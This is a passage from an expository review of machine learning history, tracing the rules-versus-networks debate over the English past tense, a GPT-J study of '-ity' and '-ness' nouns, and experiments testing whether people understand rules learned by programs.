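The network was first trained on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, and it got each output unit right almost 90% of the time. It was then trained on all 18 patterns. After 10 rounds it had learned to swap 7 and 8, but it also swapped them in the exception, like a child who starts saying "comed". It still got the exception wrong more than half the time after 40 rounds, but was nearly always right after 500. The other 17 patterns pushed the weights towards swapping, so the exception couldn't have much effect until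 those patterns had stopped causing many errors.

Anyone who looked at the weights of this small network could work out the rule, since input 7 encourages output 8 and discourages output 7. This is compatible with the psychologists' claim that the network contained no statement of the rule.

The full model was also a single layer of adjustable weights, but it needed a way to represent words. Rumelhart and McClelland broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, so that "cat" became "start-k-a", "k-a-t" and "a-t-end". Thirty-five sounds give 42,875 triples, not counting those at word boundaries, so they described the triples with a smaller set of phonetic features.

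The model did not do very well on new verbs. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* (Ling, 1994) reports that the model's output was wrong or ambiguous for 24 of the 72 regular verbs and 13 of the 14 irregular verbs outside the training set. Critics also complained that the model's childlike sequence of mistakes depended on a sudden increase in regular verbs that the experimenters had arranged during training.

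### Following a rule, storing one and fitting one

A cook follows a rule by reading an instruction in a recipe and carrying it out, whereas a falling stone fits the laws of motion without consulting them. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* discusses a harder case, taken from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. To stay upright, a cyclist has to turn the handlebars so that the curve of the path is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state that rule. It is an open question whether a cyclist's brain nevertheless contains it in some form, or whether the cyclist only fits the rule, as the stone fits the laws of motion.

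The same question arises for "walked". Speakers don't recite a rule before using the past tense. They might have one stored where they can't inspect it, as the linguists thought, or their speech might fit a rule they don't have.

Smolensky thought following rules and fitting them both had a place in psychology. In his account, people have a "conscious rule interpreter" for instructions in words, such as the equations a novice applies to a physics problem. Words suit knowledge that many people must share, because beginners can use them and others can check the result. An "intuitive processor" handles fluent speech and most other skills. Nobody has to share or check its workings, so there is less reason to expect them to take the form of sentences. Smolensky held that an exact account of this processor would be numerical, and that any account in terms of rules would be incomplete, informal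 or approximate.

In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended the opposite position. As Ling summarises their argument, a network may describe only the neural structures on which a symbol-using mind runs. Similarly, measuring the voltages in an ordinary computer's circuits would reveal no sentences, even though the computer is carrying out explicit instructions. Finding only numbers in a network therefore doesn't show that it has no rules at a higher level.

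Smolensky agreed that networks and rule-based machines can simulate each other, but he didn't think this settled the dispute. He asked whether a set of rules could give a complete and exact account of intuitive behaviour. If it could, he said, networks would be "mere implementation", which would be a real defeat for connectionism. The dispute is therefore partly a matter of evidence, because speakers and networks may depart from the rules in ways that only a numerical account can explain.

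The linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince had a more specific objection, which Ling also reports. Nothing in the 1986 network stood for "the stem" in general, so the network could not represent the rule that adding a suffix to a stem gives its past tense. Marcus (2003) compares such rules to algebraic equations, in which a variable can take any value. "Past tense = stem + ed" covers even verbs that nobody has invented yet. A network that has to learn to copy each sound in each position separately might garble a stem that contains an unfamiliar sound, and experimenters could test this.

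### The challenge to produce a better symbolic model

In 1991 Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach answered the critics with a larger network. It had two hidden layers of 200 units and extra connections that copied the input directly to the output. They trained it by backpropagation on 1,650 verbs for 24,000 passes, and it still got 11 irregular verbs wrong. They claimed that no symbolic method would do as well and invited their opponents to build a symbolic program, because they thought comparing working programs was the right way to settle the matter.

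Their own test used only 13 new verbs, all irregular, and the network got nine wrong. They did not test any new regular verbs, so their results left open whether it had learned the regular past tense pattern, which was the subject of the dispute.

Charles Ling and Marin Marinov took up the challenge in 1993 with the Symbolic Pattern Associator. It uses C4.5, the successor to ID3, to grow a separate decision tree for each position in the output. Each tree takes all the sounds of the verb as input and predicts one sound of its past tense.

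They also changed how a tree handles a value that did not appear in training. In Ling's spelling example, the program has been trained only on "afford, afforded", "eat, ate", "launch, launched" and "leave, left", and has to produce the first letter of the past tense of "create". None of the training verbs begins with c, so ID3 would choose the most common answer, which is a tie between a and l. The new program copies the c, because copying the first letter works for three of the four training verbs, while always answering a or always answering l works for only two.

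This default amounts to the rule "if the input is X, the output is X", where X can be any sound. It gives the trees a limited version of the variable that Pinker and Prince had found missing from the network. Ling and Marinov supplied the idea of copying, and the program learned from the examples where to use it.

MacWhinney replied in the same year with a new version of the network, which got 80.0% of 102 new verbs right. He considered this very close to the trees' score and said one should expect such a result, because two powerful systems will extract every regularity from the same data. If he was right, this would also explain the similar scores in other comparisons of networks and rule learners.

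### How much the encoding mattered

Ling tested this in 1994 by training both kinds of program on the same 500 verbs and testing them on another 500, in three separate runs. A past tense counted as correct only if every sound in it was correct.

Ling encoded the sounds in two ways. The first, which MacWhinney and Leinbach had used, represented each sound as a set of phonetic features, such as whether it was voiced or nasal. His version had 10 features for each of 18 positions, so both programs had 180 yes-or-no inputs and 180 outputs. The second represented each sound as a single symbol. The trees could use the symbols directly, while the network had a separate unit for each symbol in each position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new verbs, averaged over the three runs.

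| Encoding | Learner | Regular verbs | Irregular verbs | All verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic features | Network | 61.7 | 13.1 | 56.6 |
| Phonetic features | Trees | 59.4 | 11.7 | 54.4 |
| Phoneme symbols | Network | 60.3 | 15.0 | 55.6 |
| Phoneme symbols | Trees | 82.4 | 23.9 | 76.3 |

With identical features, the network did slightly better than the decision trees. The trees led by about 20 points only when they used phoneme symbols, which did not improve the network's performance.

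One likely reason is that small errors add up. With features, the trees make 180 decisions about each verb, and sounds such as t and d differ only in voicing, so one wrong decision is enough to spoil the word. Ling also tried codes with no phonetic meaning. In one, each sound was a string of 46 bits, and any two strings differed in at least 20 places, so a string with nine wrong bits was still closer to the right sound than to any other. With this code the trees scored 77.2%, almost the same as the 78.3% they got from phoneme symbols on the same set of shorter verbs. The symbols had apparently helped mostly by giving some protection against small errors. The network scored 67.4% with the same code. This ten-point gap is a better measure of the trees' advantage than the 20-point gap, because both programs had the same inputs and outputs.

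Ling then trained the programs only on regular verbs and tested them on all the remaining regular verbs. These percentages come from a single run.

| Verbs in training | Network without copy connections | Network with copy connections | Trees without the copying default | Trees with the copying default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 30.0 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 24.9 | 34.6 | 58.6 | 72.9 |
| 300 | 58.2 | 59.8 | 83.7 | 87.0 |
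| 500 | 67.9 | 82.6 | 89.0 | 92.5 |
| 1,000 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 92.4 | 93.5 |

The copying default added 25 points with 50 verbs but about one point with 1,000, by which stage the network with copy connections had nearly caught up. Most of the networks' errors were in the stem, where they changed or dropped sounds that were absent from their training data. Pinker and Prince had pointed to this weakness in their objection. English speakers easily add the regular ending to unfamiliar-sounding stems.

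MacWhinney's 80% depended on another change of encoding. The new encoding aligned verbs at their last sound and gave the suffix its own place in the output, so for a regular verb the rest of the output was identical to the input. When Ling gave the trees the same encoding and the same number of verbs, they averaged 89.0%. This is weaker evidence than the larger tests, because the nine-point difference is only about nine of 102 verbs and MacWhinney had reported only one run.

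The trees' rules were explicit but narrower than the rule in a grammar book. In one of Ling's examples, if the fourth sound is k and there is no fifth, the fifth sound of the past tense is t. This rule covers only verbs of four sounds, so a verb of five sounds needs another. Ling pointed out that a further program could combine such rules into general ones about stems and voiced consonants, which would be hard to do with a table of weights.

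### A network that learns to copy in every position

Bullinaria (1994) replied within months in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs: Connectionism Fights Back*, reusing Ling's main title, and complained that Ling had beaten an unusually poor network.

Bullinaria's network reads a verb through a 13-sound window that slides along the word, and at each position it produces one output for the sound in the middle. It uses the same weights at every position, so once it has learned to copy a k at the start of a word, it can usually copy one anywhere. Two markers at the end of the verb leave room for a suffix.

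When a past tense has fewer sounds than the input has items, the output needs a blank. The input for "bar" has five items, its three sounds and the two markers, but "barred" has only four sounds, so the blank can go in any of five places. Earlier researchers had inserted blanks by hand. Bullinaria's program instead compared the network's current output with all five arrangements and trained the network towards the closest one.

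After training on 500 verbs, this network got 82.9% of new verbs right, compared with 76.3% for Ling's trees. It did better on regular verbs (89.5% against 82.4%) and worse on irregular ones (16.2% against 23.9%). The test sets differed because Bullinaria included verbs that did not fit the template behind Ling's figures. With regular verbs alone, the network scored 83.6% after 100 training verbs, 98.5% after 300 and 100% after 1,000. The trees scored higher only with 50 training verbs.

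If Bullinaria's explanation for the improvement is right and the new network can apply what it learns in any position, each verb gives it about as many examples of copying as the verb has sounds, which is five on average. The older kind of network should then need about five times as many verbs to do as well. It did, scoring 82.6% with 500 regular verbs, while the new one scored 83.6% with 100.

More could be learned from the verbs than MacWhinney's own network had learned. It scored about 56%, while another network, trained on a sample of the same collection, scored about 83%. That difference is larger than any between Ling's networks and trees trained on the same 500 verbs.

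Bullinaria also looked for rules in one of the trained networks. When given each of the 36 sounds by itself, the network copied 35. It failed on "sh", probably because that sound is also the second half of "ch" in this notation, and "catch" and "teach" lose it in "caught" and "taught". Bullinaria then put each sound at the end of a verb, and the network chose the right suffix for every ending that had occurred in training. This is a simple form of rule extraction by querying, and Bullinaria described the results as the basis of a set of "implicit production rules". In 1986, the main attraction of the past-tense network had been its lack of rules. Eight years later, Bullinaria defended networks partly on the grounds that rules could be recovered from them. The two positions are consistent because the network still contained no statement of those rules.

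### A program that writes out the rule and its exceptions

In 1995 Mooney and Califf, in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, dealt with the problem of position by using inductive logic programming, which learns rules in first-order logic. Variables in these rules can stand for whole objects, in this case strings of letters of any length. Their program, FOIDL, started with background knowledge of how to split a word into two parts. It could then express the main rule for verbs of every length as "the past tense is the verb followed by 'ed'".

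Irregular verbs had caused trouble for FOIL, an earlier logic program of Quinlan's. It quickly found the rule for adding "ed", but the rule was wrong for some verbs, so FOIL kept adding conditions to it and ended up with more than 40 rules. FOIDL learns an ordered list instead, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. It finds the general rules first and puts the exceptions above them. From 250 verbs in ordinary spelling it learned seven rules, including these, in the order in which it applies them:

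- If the verb ends in "ep", replace those letters with "pt" (sleep, slept).
- If the verb begins with "s" and ends with "m", add "med" (slam, slammed).
- If the verb ends in "e", add "d".
- Otherwise, add "ed".

A reader can find mistakes in FOIDL's rules without running the program. FOIDL would turn "step" into "stpt" and "seem" into "seemmed" unless it had memorised those verbs separately. To find such mistakes in a network, someone would have to think of testing it on those verbs.

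The printed rules leave out the verbs that FOIDL memorised, an average of 38 when it trained on 500 verbs in phonetic spelling. About 49 verbs in such a sample would be irregular, so it probably learned most of them one by one. A short set of rules with a list of exceptions looks rather like Pinker's theory, in which speakers use a rule for regular verbs and memory for the rest. But Pinker thinks this memory works partly by similarity, which is why people sometimes offer "splung" as the past tense of an invented verb, "spling". FOIDL memorises each verb in isolation, so storing "arise, arose" does not help it with any other verb.

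FOIDL was more accurate with 100 training verbs than Ling's best trees had been with 500. Mooney and Califf averaged their results over ten trials with 500 test verbs each, so the result did not depend on one lucky sample. However, they compared FOIDL with Ling's network, and Bullinaria's had done much better. FOIDL was also slow, taking nearly 18 hours on average to learn from 500 verbs. Its success shows that a short list of rules and exceptions can capture the past tense very well, but not that speakers have such a list. Mooney and Califf made no psychological claims.

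### Evidence from speakers

*Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (McClelland and Patterson, 2002) sets out what each theory predicts about people. If Pinker was right that people store a rule, a child should acquire it suddenly, it should apply equally to every stem, and brain damage should be able to destroy it while sparing irregular verbs. A network should learn gradually, respond to the sound and meaning of each verb, and use the same connections for regular and irregular verbs. McClelland and Patterson concluded that the evidence supported the network on all these points. McClelland was defending a theory he had helped create, and some of the evidence was stronger than the rest.

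The evidence about timing was poor on both sides. Supporters of the rule had noted that one child, Adam, went from marking 0% of regular past tenses to marking 100% during the three months in which he first made a mistake like "goed". The 100% figure came from only eight verbs, and James Hoeffner replied that the same records could equally well show a rise from 24% to 44% over six months. His analysis of three children fitted a gradual increase.

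The evidence about sound was better. English has more than 300 verbs that end in an unvoiced fricative, like "rush" and "laugh", and all of them are regular in the collection that Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes studied. People rated the regular past tense of an invented verb higher when the verb belonged to a reliably regular group like this one. A rule that applies equally to every stem doesn't predict this difference, but Albright and Hayes's rule-learning program does, because it gives each rule a score for reliability. The result counts against Pinker's all-or-nothing rule, but not against every kind of rule.

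Evidence from patients with brain damage seemed at first to favour Pinker. One patient produced the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs, 20% of regular ones and 5% of invented ones. McClelland and Patterson pointed out that the regular past tenses in the test ended in an average of 2.0 consonants and the irregular ones in 1.2. A patient who had trouble pronouncing consonant clusters would therefore have done worse on the regular verbs even without losing a rule.

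Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and thought it was unclear who had won. Networks then became much more accurate. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a type of network developed for translation, which reads a whole word and then produces another word, one sound at a time. It learned almost all of its training verbs, including irregular ones, and they argued that this answered most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. They also reported that it treated invented verbs much as people do.

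Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested that last claim in 2019 by training the network repeatedly from different random starting weights. They found that the network, though highly accurate on real verbs, was not a good model of speakers. Its agreement with people's judgements varied a good deal from run to run. Even when they combined the runs, treating each as one person in an experiment, it agreed with people less well than Albright and Hayes's older rule learner did.

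### Rules or analogy in a language model

A large language model can also produce "ricked", but it could do so either by applying a rule or by comparing "rick" with verbs it has seen, such as "kick" and "pick". In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) looked for a case in which rules and analogy would give different answers, and chose nouns formed by adding "-ity" or "-ness" to adjectives. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" (availability) and those in "-ish" take "-ness" (selfishness), but adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary.

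The researchers studied GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could train two much simpler programs on the adjectives and nouns in the same text. One, Albright and Hayes's rule learner, compares pairs of words, works out rules of increasing generality, and applies the most reliable one that fits. The other, an analogy program, keeps all the pairs, measures how similar a new adjective is to those that take each ending, and chooses the ending with more support. Each program had two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence, which gave common words more influence.

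The team then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and checked that neither the adjectives nor their nouns appeared in the training text. For one of them, "pepulative", the rule learner chose "-ity" because its most reliable rule for adjectives in "-tive" adds that ending. The analogy program that counted occurrences chose "-ness", mainly because of similar words such as "manipulativeness", which occurs 1,544 times in the text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". GPT-J also preferred "-ness".

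The table shows how often each program made the same choice as GPT-J, in percentages averaged over 12 different prompts.

| Adjective ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Analogy, counting words | Analogy, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

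As expected, the regular endings did not distinguish between the theories. On the variable ones, the analogy program that counted occurrences came closest to GPT-J. Its lead over the better rule learner was 4.6 points for "-ous" and 2.6 points for "-ive", though Hofmann and colleagues call this a much better match. The "-ive" lead amounts to about one adjective in 50 and is not statistically significant. The analogy program that counted each word once did worse than both rule learners. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J about three times in ten, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

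The results for "-able" and "-ish" left open the possibility that GPT-J uses rules for regular endings and analogy for the others. In the preprint of the study, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) wrote out rules that would choose the ending, such as "-ness" after "-ed", "-ing", "-ish" and "-less", and "-ity" after "-able", "-al", "-ar" and "-ic". In theories of this kind, speakers do not store the words that a rule produces, so a word's frequency should not matter.

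To test this, the team took nouns that occur in the training text with only one of the two endings, "-ity" or "-ness", and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred the real noun to the alternative. The preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred up to ten times. This was true of all ten adjective endings they tested, with every prompt. Frequency made the most difference where the choice between "-ity" and "-ness" was least predictable. They concluded that GPT-J does not use rules for any of these adjective endings.

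That conclusion goes beyond what the test shows. Training a language model raises the probability of words that appear often in its training data, and this would happen even if the model also had a rule for new words. A model that combined memory with graded rules would produce the same pattern, because it would rely on memory most where its rules were least reliable. The frequency test does rule out the theory that GPT-J keeps no trace of regular words. The evidence about words it has never seen comes from the test with invented adjectives, where the margins were narrow. Both tests compare only outputs, and nobody in this study looked inside GPT-J for something that works like a rule or an analogy.

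The team also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The analogy program that counted each word once agreed with the majority most often, on 76% of the "-ive" adjectives and 64% of the "-ous" ones. GPT-J agreed on 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a more capable model whose training text is not public, agreed on only 44% and 40%. The speakers came from a university community and may not speak much like the people who wrote the web pages in GPT-J's training text. Hofmann and colleagues think the models agreed less mainly because people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the models give too much weight to how often each word occurs.

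## Whether readable rules are understood

Rule learners such as FOIDL print lists of rules that a person can read. For decades most advocates assumed that readers would also understand the rules, and few checked. Researchers have since run trials in which people study learned rules and then take a test. The rules helped some readers a great deal, but in one experiment they made players worse at a game.

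### From readable form to tested understanding

Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, stated rule-learning researchers' goal as a "comprehensibility postulate". A learning program should produce symbolic descriptions that resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human expert would write after seeing the same cases. Each part of a description should make sense as a single piece of information and translate directly into ordinary language.

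The short rule for purple seed stain that Michalski's group published in the same year meets only half of this standard. It is easy to put into words, but it does not mention purple. The postulate also did not include a way to check whether a reader had understood a description.

William Clancey had already run into this problem with rules that experts had written themselves. MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, used such rules to advise doctors on infections, and Clancey built a program called GUIDON to teach the same rules to medical students. He wrote in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that students would, in theory, find the experts' rules understandable and useful, but one of his examples shows what went wrong. A rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight is short and easy to apply, but it leaves out the reason. The drug stains developing teeth, and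 a student who knows only the rule cannot tell when a doctor might sensibly break it.

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, the last of which depends on how well readers perform. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, describe them in this way:

- **Weak:** the program predicts better as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** the program also gives its hypotheses in symbolic form.
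- **Ultra-strong:** the program also teaches its hypothesis to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the training data alone.

An ordinary neural network meets only the weak criterion. ID3 and FOIDL meet the strong one by printing a tree or a list. Nobody can tell from the printout whether they meet the ultra-strong one, because that depends on the readers and what they could have worked out for themselves. Someone who studied the seven bean plants might find the two blight rules unaided, and then printing the rules would not help them, however clear the rules were.

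A decision tree with 500 nodes is also strong in Michie's sense. It has about 250 leaves, each giving one rule, and reaching a leaf takes at least eight tests on average. A person looking at the tree could classify a new case in a minute or two, but hardly anyone could do so from memory, and few readers could say what the tree as a whole had learned. Mues, Baesens and colleagues point out that a tree often has to repeat the same subtree in several places, which can make it too large for the experts who have to validate it. They discuss diagrams with merging branches as an alternative.

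### How accuracy became the usual measure

Michie judged learning programs on two scales, accuracy and comprehensibility. Muggleton and colleagues argue that comprehensibility dropped out because nobody had a ready way to measure it, whereas anyone with a test set could calculate accuracy. They cite Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook as an example of a later definition of machine learning that uses only one scale. Muggleton writes in *Inductive Programming*, a set of teaching notes, that this scale was predictive accuracy.

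Mitchell's definition is broader than that. He says a program learns if its performance on some task improves with experience, according to some measure. He left the measure open, so a score on a comprehension test would qualify. Elsewhere in the book he praised if-then rules for being readable, and he recommended neural networks for problems where people do not need to understand what the program has learned.

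Other researchers kept understandability in their definitions. In 1996, Usama Fayyad, Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro and Padhraic Smyth defined knowledge discovery in databases as finding patterns that are, among other things, "ultimately understandable". A major AI conference had held a workshop on comprehensibility in machine learning the year before.

The best support for the argument about measurement comes from the work of Michie, who proposed the ultra-strong criterion. The StatLog book, which he co-edited in 1994, lists comprehensibility among the qualities that matter in a classifier, but its tables of results give error rates, running times and memory use, with no column for comprehensibility.

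Shared data made accuracy even easier to report. In 1987 David Aha and other graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, set up the archive that now holds the MONK's problems and hundreds of other data sets. A researcher could download the soybean file, run a new program and have a score the same day, but testing whether an expert understood the output still required finding a plant pathologist. Pat Langley, the founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, complained in 2011 that the archive had encouraged contests over small differences in accuracy.

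Neither explanation covers images and speech, where networks became so accurate that no readable model came close. The timing of the revival also suggests that the lack of an agreed measure of comprehensibility was not the only reason interest in interpretability had faded. Interest returned without such a measure in the 2010s, when companies and public bodies were using opaque models for decisions about credit, medicine and crime. By 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA was funding a programme on explainable AI. Muggleton and colleagues found that many papers of this period stressed the need for comprehensibility but few tested it on people.

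People can inspect the 500-node tree, but that doesn't mean they can understand it. Some writers still assume that rules in a readable form will be understood. *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021), for example, says that learned logic programs are "inspectable by humans and therefore provide transparency and comprehensibility".

### What students could do with learned programs

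Muggleton and colleagues based their measure on school reading tests. They define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people from a given group can use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The same rules can therefore score differently for pathologists and farmers.

Their first experiment tested 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each student saw a family tree and four short programs that defined grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called each relation "p". Half of the programs each student saw included a helper called "p1", which meant "parent". Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw meaningless labels. The students answered seven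 questions about each program, such as whether p held between two named people, and tried to give p a meaningful name.

| Relation | Rules without helper | Rules with helper | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score of students who gave a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
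| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised a relation used its program better. Finding the name may have helped them, but answering the questions correctly could also have led them to the name. Instructing students to think of a name first did not improve their scores. Many students got most of the answers right without knowing what the program meant. The 46 students who gave a wrong name for grandfather still averaged more than five out of seven.

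The test was also more lenient than the definition because the page with the first question showed the program again. A student could follow the rules step by step, as with the 500-node tree, without having learned them.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The team disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry, in which certain pairs of substances were "exothermic". They gave the examples to Metagol, an ILP program, which learned a correct set of rules. Another 43 Osnabrück students took part. One group of 22 first saw only the examples and tried to work out the rules. Thirteen of them wrote down an answer, and one of those answers was correct.

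Without that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second, equivalent test. The other 21 students saw the rules without trying to find them first, and averaged 4.33. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant. Practice therefore cannot explain most of the improvement, because the students who had not practiced on the problem also scored far above 1.76.

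The size of the gain is harder to interpret. Five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing on those alone would give an average of 2.5. Students who had only the examples averaged 1.76, so many of them probably gave up on some questions. Part of the gain may have come from students attempting more questions once they had something to work with.

Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning, and it fits Michie's wording. However, the readers were well suited to the task, because they knew Prolog and everybody learns the hidden concept in childhood. The benefit also depends on the program having learned the right rules, as the team notes, since readers who understand a wrong rule will repeat its mistakes.

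### Explanations that made players worse

Two years later some of the same researchers found that correct rules can do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, had a program called MIPlain learn to win at noughts and crosses. Its rules depend on "pairs", meaning two marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- **To win in one move:** complete a line.
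- **To win in two:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **To win in three:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two.

The team found no consistent effect when it first tested explanations of these rules on students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and workers recruited online. Many of the adults already played well, and the pupils seemed to have more information than they could take in.

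The researchers then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players claim nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible wins correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice. Participants answered 15 questions, trained on example positions and answered 15 more. During training everyone saw which moves were correct, and half also saw text and pictures explaining why, based on MIPlain's rules.

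The main analysis compared 29 online workers who received explanations with 29 who did not. The explanations improved play when a win was two moves away (p = 0.028) and made no difference when it was one move away. When it was three moves away, players with explanations did worse after training than before (p = 0.005). A second sample, of students at Bamberg, was too small to be informative, with two people in one group and seven in the other.

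Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". A rule must be simple enough for people to learn, and applying it must take less effort than solving the problem without it. They estimated effort by adding up the symbols a computer handles when running the rule. A nine-square board counts as 10, and a single move as 34. The rule for a one-move win takes as much effort as looking for the winning move directly, so it cannot help. The rule for a two-move win saves effort because counting pairs replaces a search through possible replies. The three-move rule also saves effort, but it expands to seven clauses, and players seem to have learned only part of it.

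This account fits the results, but the team derived one of the account's two limits from the same experiment. They judged from players' written descriptions that the online workers could manage about two clauses and the students about four, then used those limits to explain why seven was too many. Three rules are also very few for testing a theory with two limits. The harmful effect still matters because the three-move rule was correct, explicit and only a few lines long.

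The written descriptions also show that some players could state little of a rule. Online workers who had seen explanations described 37 of their two-move decisions, and the team rated two of those as good. Nobody in any group gave a good description for a three-move win.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Experts adapted the explanations by hand for both MIPlain and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), in which a series of explanations helped people rediscover merge sort, a method of putting items in order. Adapting explanations by hand takes work for every new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tried to automate that work with language models.

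The subject was finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best first test splits the suspect parts evenly, according to the same measure of information that ID3 uses to choose a feature. With eight suspect parts, a test that divides them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that isolates a single part gives 0.54. An ILP program learned this strategy from circuits, and several language models turned its rules into plain English. Three language models, including two that had helped write the explanations, scored them, and human experts chose from the highest-scoring ones. Some high-scoring explanations of one task ignored the circuit's structure and were wrong, so the experts did not choose them.

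The team recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Forty of them learned without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by experts. All 144 then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks.

In a further analysis, the experts' explanations helped people who had started well, at least on circuits. The language models' explanations did not help them, although the judging models had rated explanations of this kind above hand-written templates. Ai and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the language models wrote too much for such a simple task. But the evidence that the experts' explanations helped is thin, because the team divided people into strong and weak starters by a single question, and only 56 strong starters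 remained across the three groups. The team described this part of the work as exploratory.

People can also learn from a machine that prints no rules. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), players learned a game by watching players from the previous generation, and in some populations the first generation included trained machines. The machines had learned to accept early losses in order to earn more points overall. People who could watch them earned about 405 points more than people in all-human populations, and the fourth generation, which had only indirect contact with the machines, still earned about 229 more. Some players could describe the strategy in words.

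The machines improved human performance, which is the aim of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, but they did not meet the strong criterion it builds on. His scale assumes that people learn from a program by reading its written output. In practice, his three levels do not always build on one another, because people can learn from a program that writes nothing down and can fail to learn from one that writes a great deal.

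How much a printed rule helps also depends on how much people can learn from examples alone. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) gave 40 participants, and then 220 online, puzzles in which they had to infer an abstract rule and apply it. Most people did well, but their success depended strongly on how complex the rule was. Those who got a puzzle wrong often gave the same wrong answer. Explaining the simple rules in such puzzles would help little, and the Island Game suggests that the complex ones may be too much for a reader to absorb.

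*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) nevertheless proposes ultra-strong learning as a central aim for AI systems that do research. It adds that different scientists may need different explanations, which is consistent with the definition Muggleton and colleagues use. A system could therefore meet the criterion for one laboratory but not for another, even with the same discovery.

### The same model in different layouts

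Layout affects understanding even when the content stays the same. Huysmans and colleagues tested this in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) by giving people problems to solve with decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules or oblique rules, which test weighted sums. A decision table lists the combinations of conditions in a grid with a conclusion for each, so a reader only has to find the right entry. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other formats, and most preferred tables.

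A tree can be rewritten as a table or a set of rules that gives the same answers. If readers do better with the table, reporting only that a model "consists of rules" leaves out its format, which affects how well people can use it. In another study from 2011, which Muggleton and colleagues summarise, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked people to rank models by how understandable they seemed, and trees ranked above rules. However, they collected only opinions and did not test whether participants could use the models they preferred.

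Whether rules are ordered also affects how well people understand them. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared ordered decision lists, like FOIDL's, with decision sets, in which each rule applies on its own. People using decision sets answered questions faster and more accurately, and were three times as accurate when they described a class in their own words. The team was introducing decision sets as a new method, with decision lists as the baseline, but the result has an obvious explanation. FOIDL's last rule, "otherwise, add 'ed'", is short, but to know which verbs it covers, a reader has to rule out everything above it, including the memorised exceptions.

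### What experts will accept

Experts may understand a rule and still refuse to use it. Michael Pazzani, Subramani Mani and William Shankle studied this in 2001 with rules for medical problems, including dementia screening. They ran a rule learner with and without a constraint that each finding could count only in the direction medical knowledge suggests. With the constraint, for example, failing a memory question could count as evidence for dementia but never against it.

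The constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them. An unconstrained learner can pick up a backwards condition from a few unusual patients, and a doctor who reads it has good reason to distrust the whole rule. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, by Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, calls a model's agreement with what experts already know "justifiability" and proposes a way to measure it as a separate quality, alongside accuracy and comprehensibility.

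In studies of readable rules, a doctor's willingness to use a rule is poor evidence of whether she understands it. She may accept a rule because it sounds familiar, or reject it because she understood it and saw what was wrong with it.

### Whether fewer rules are easier to understand

Researchers who report comprehensibility without testing readers usually count rules or conditions. This is reasonable when the difference is very large, since no trial is needed to show that one counting rule is easier to understand than 184,756 conjunctions. The harm from the three-move rule in the Island Game also fits the idea that longer rules are harder to understand.

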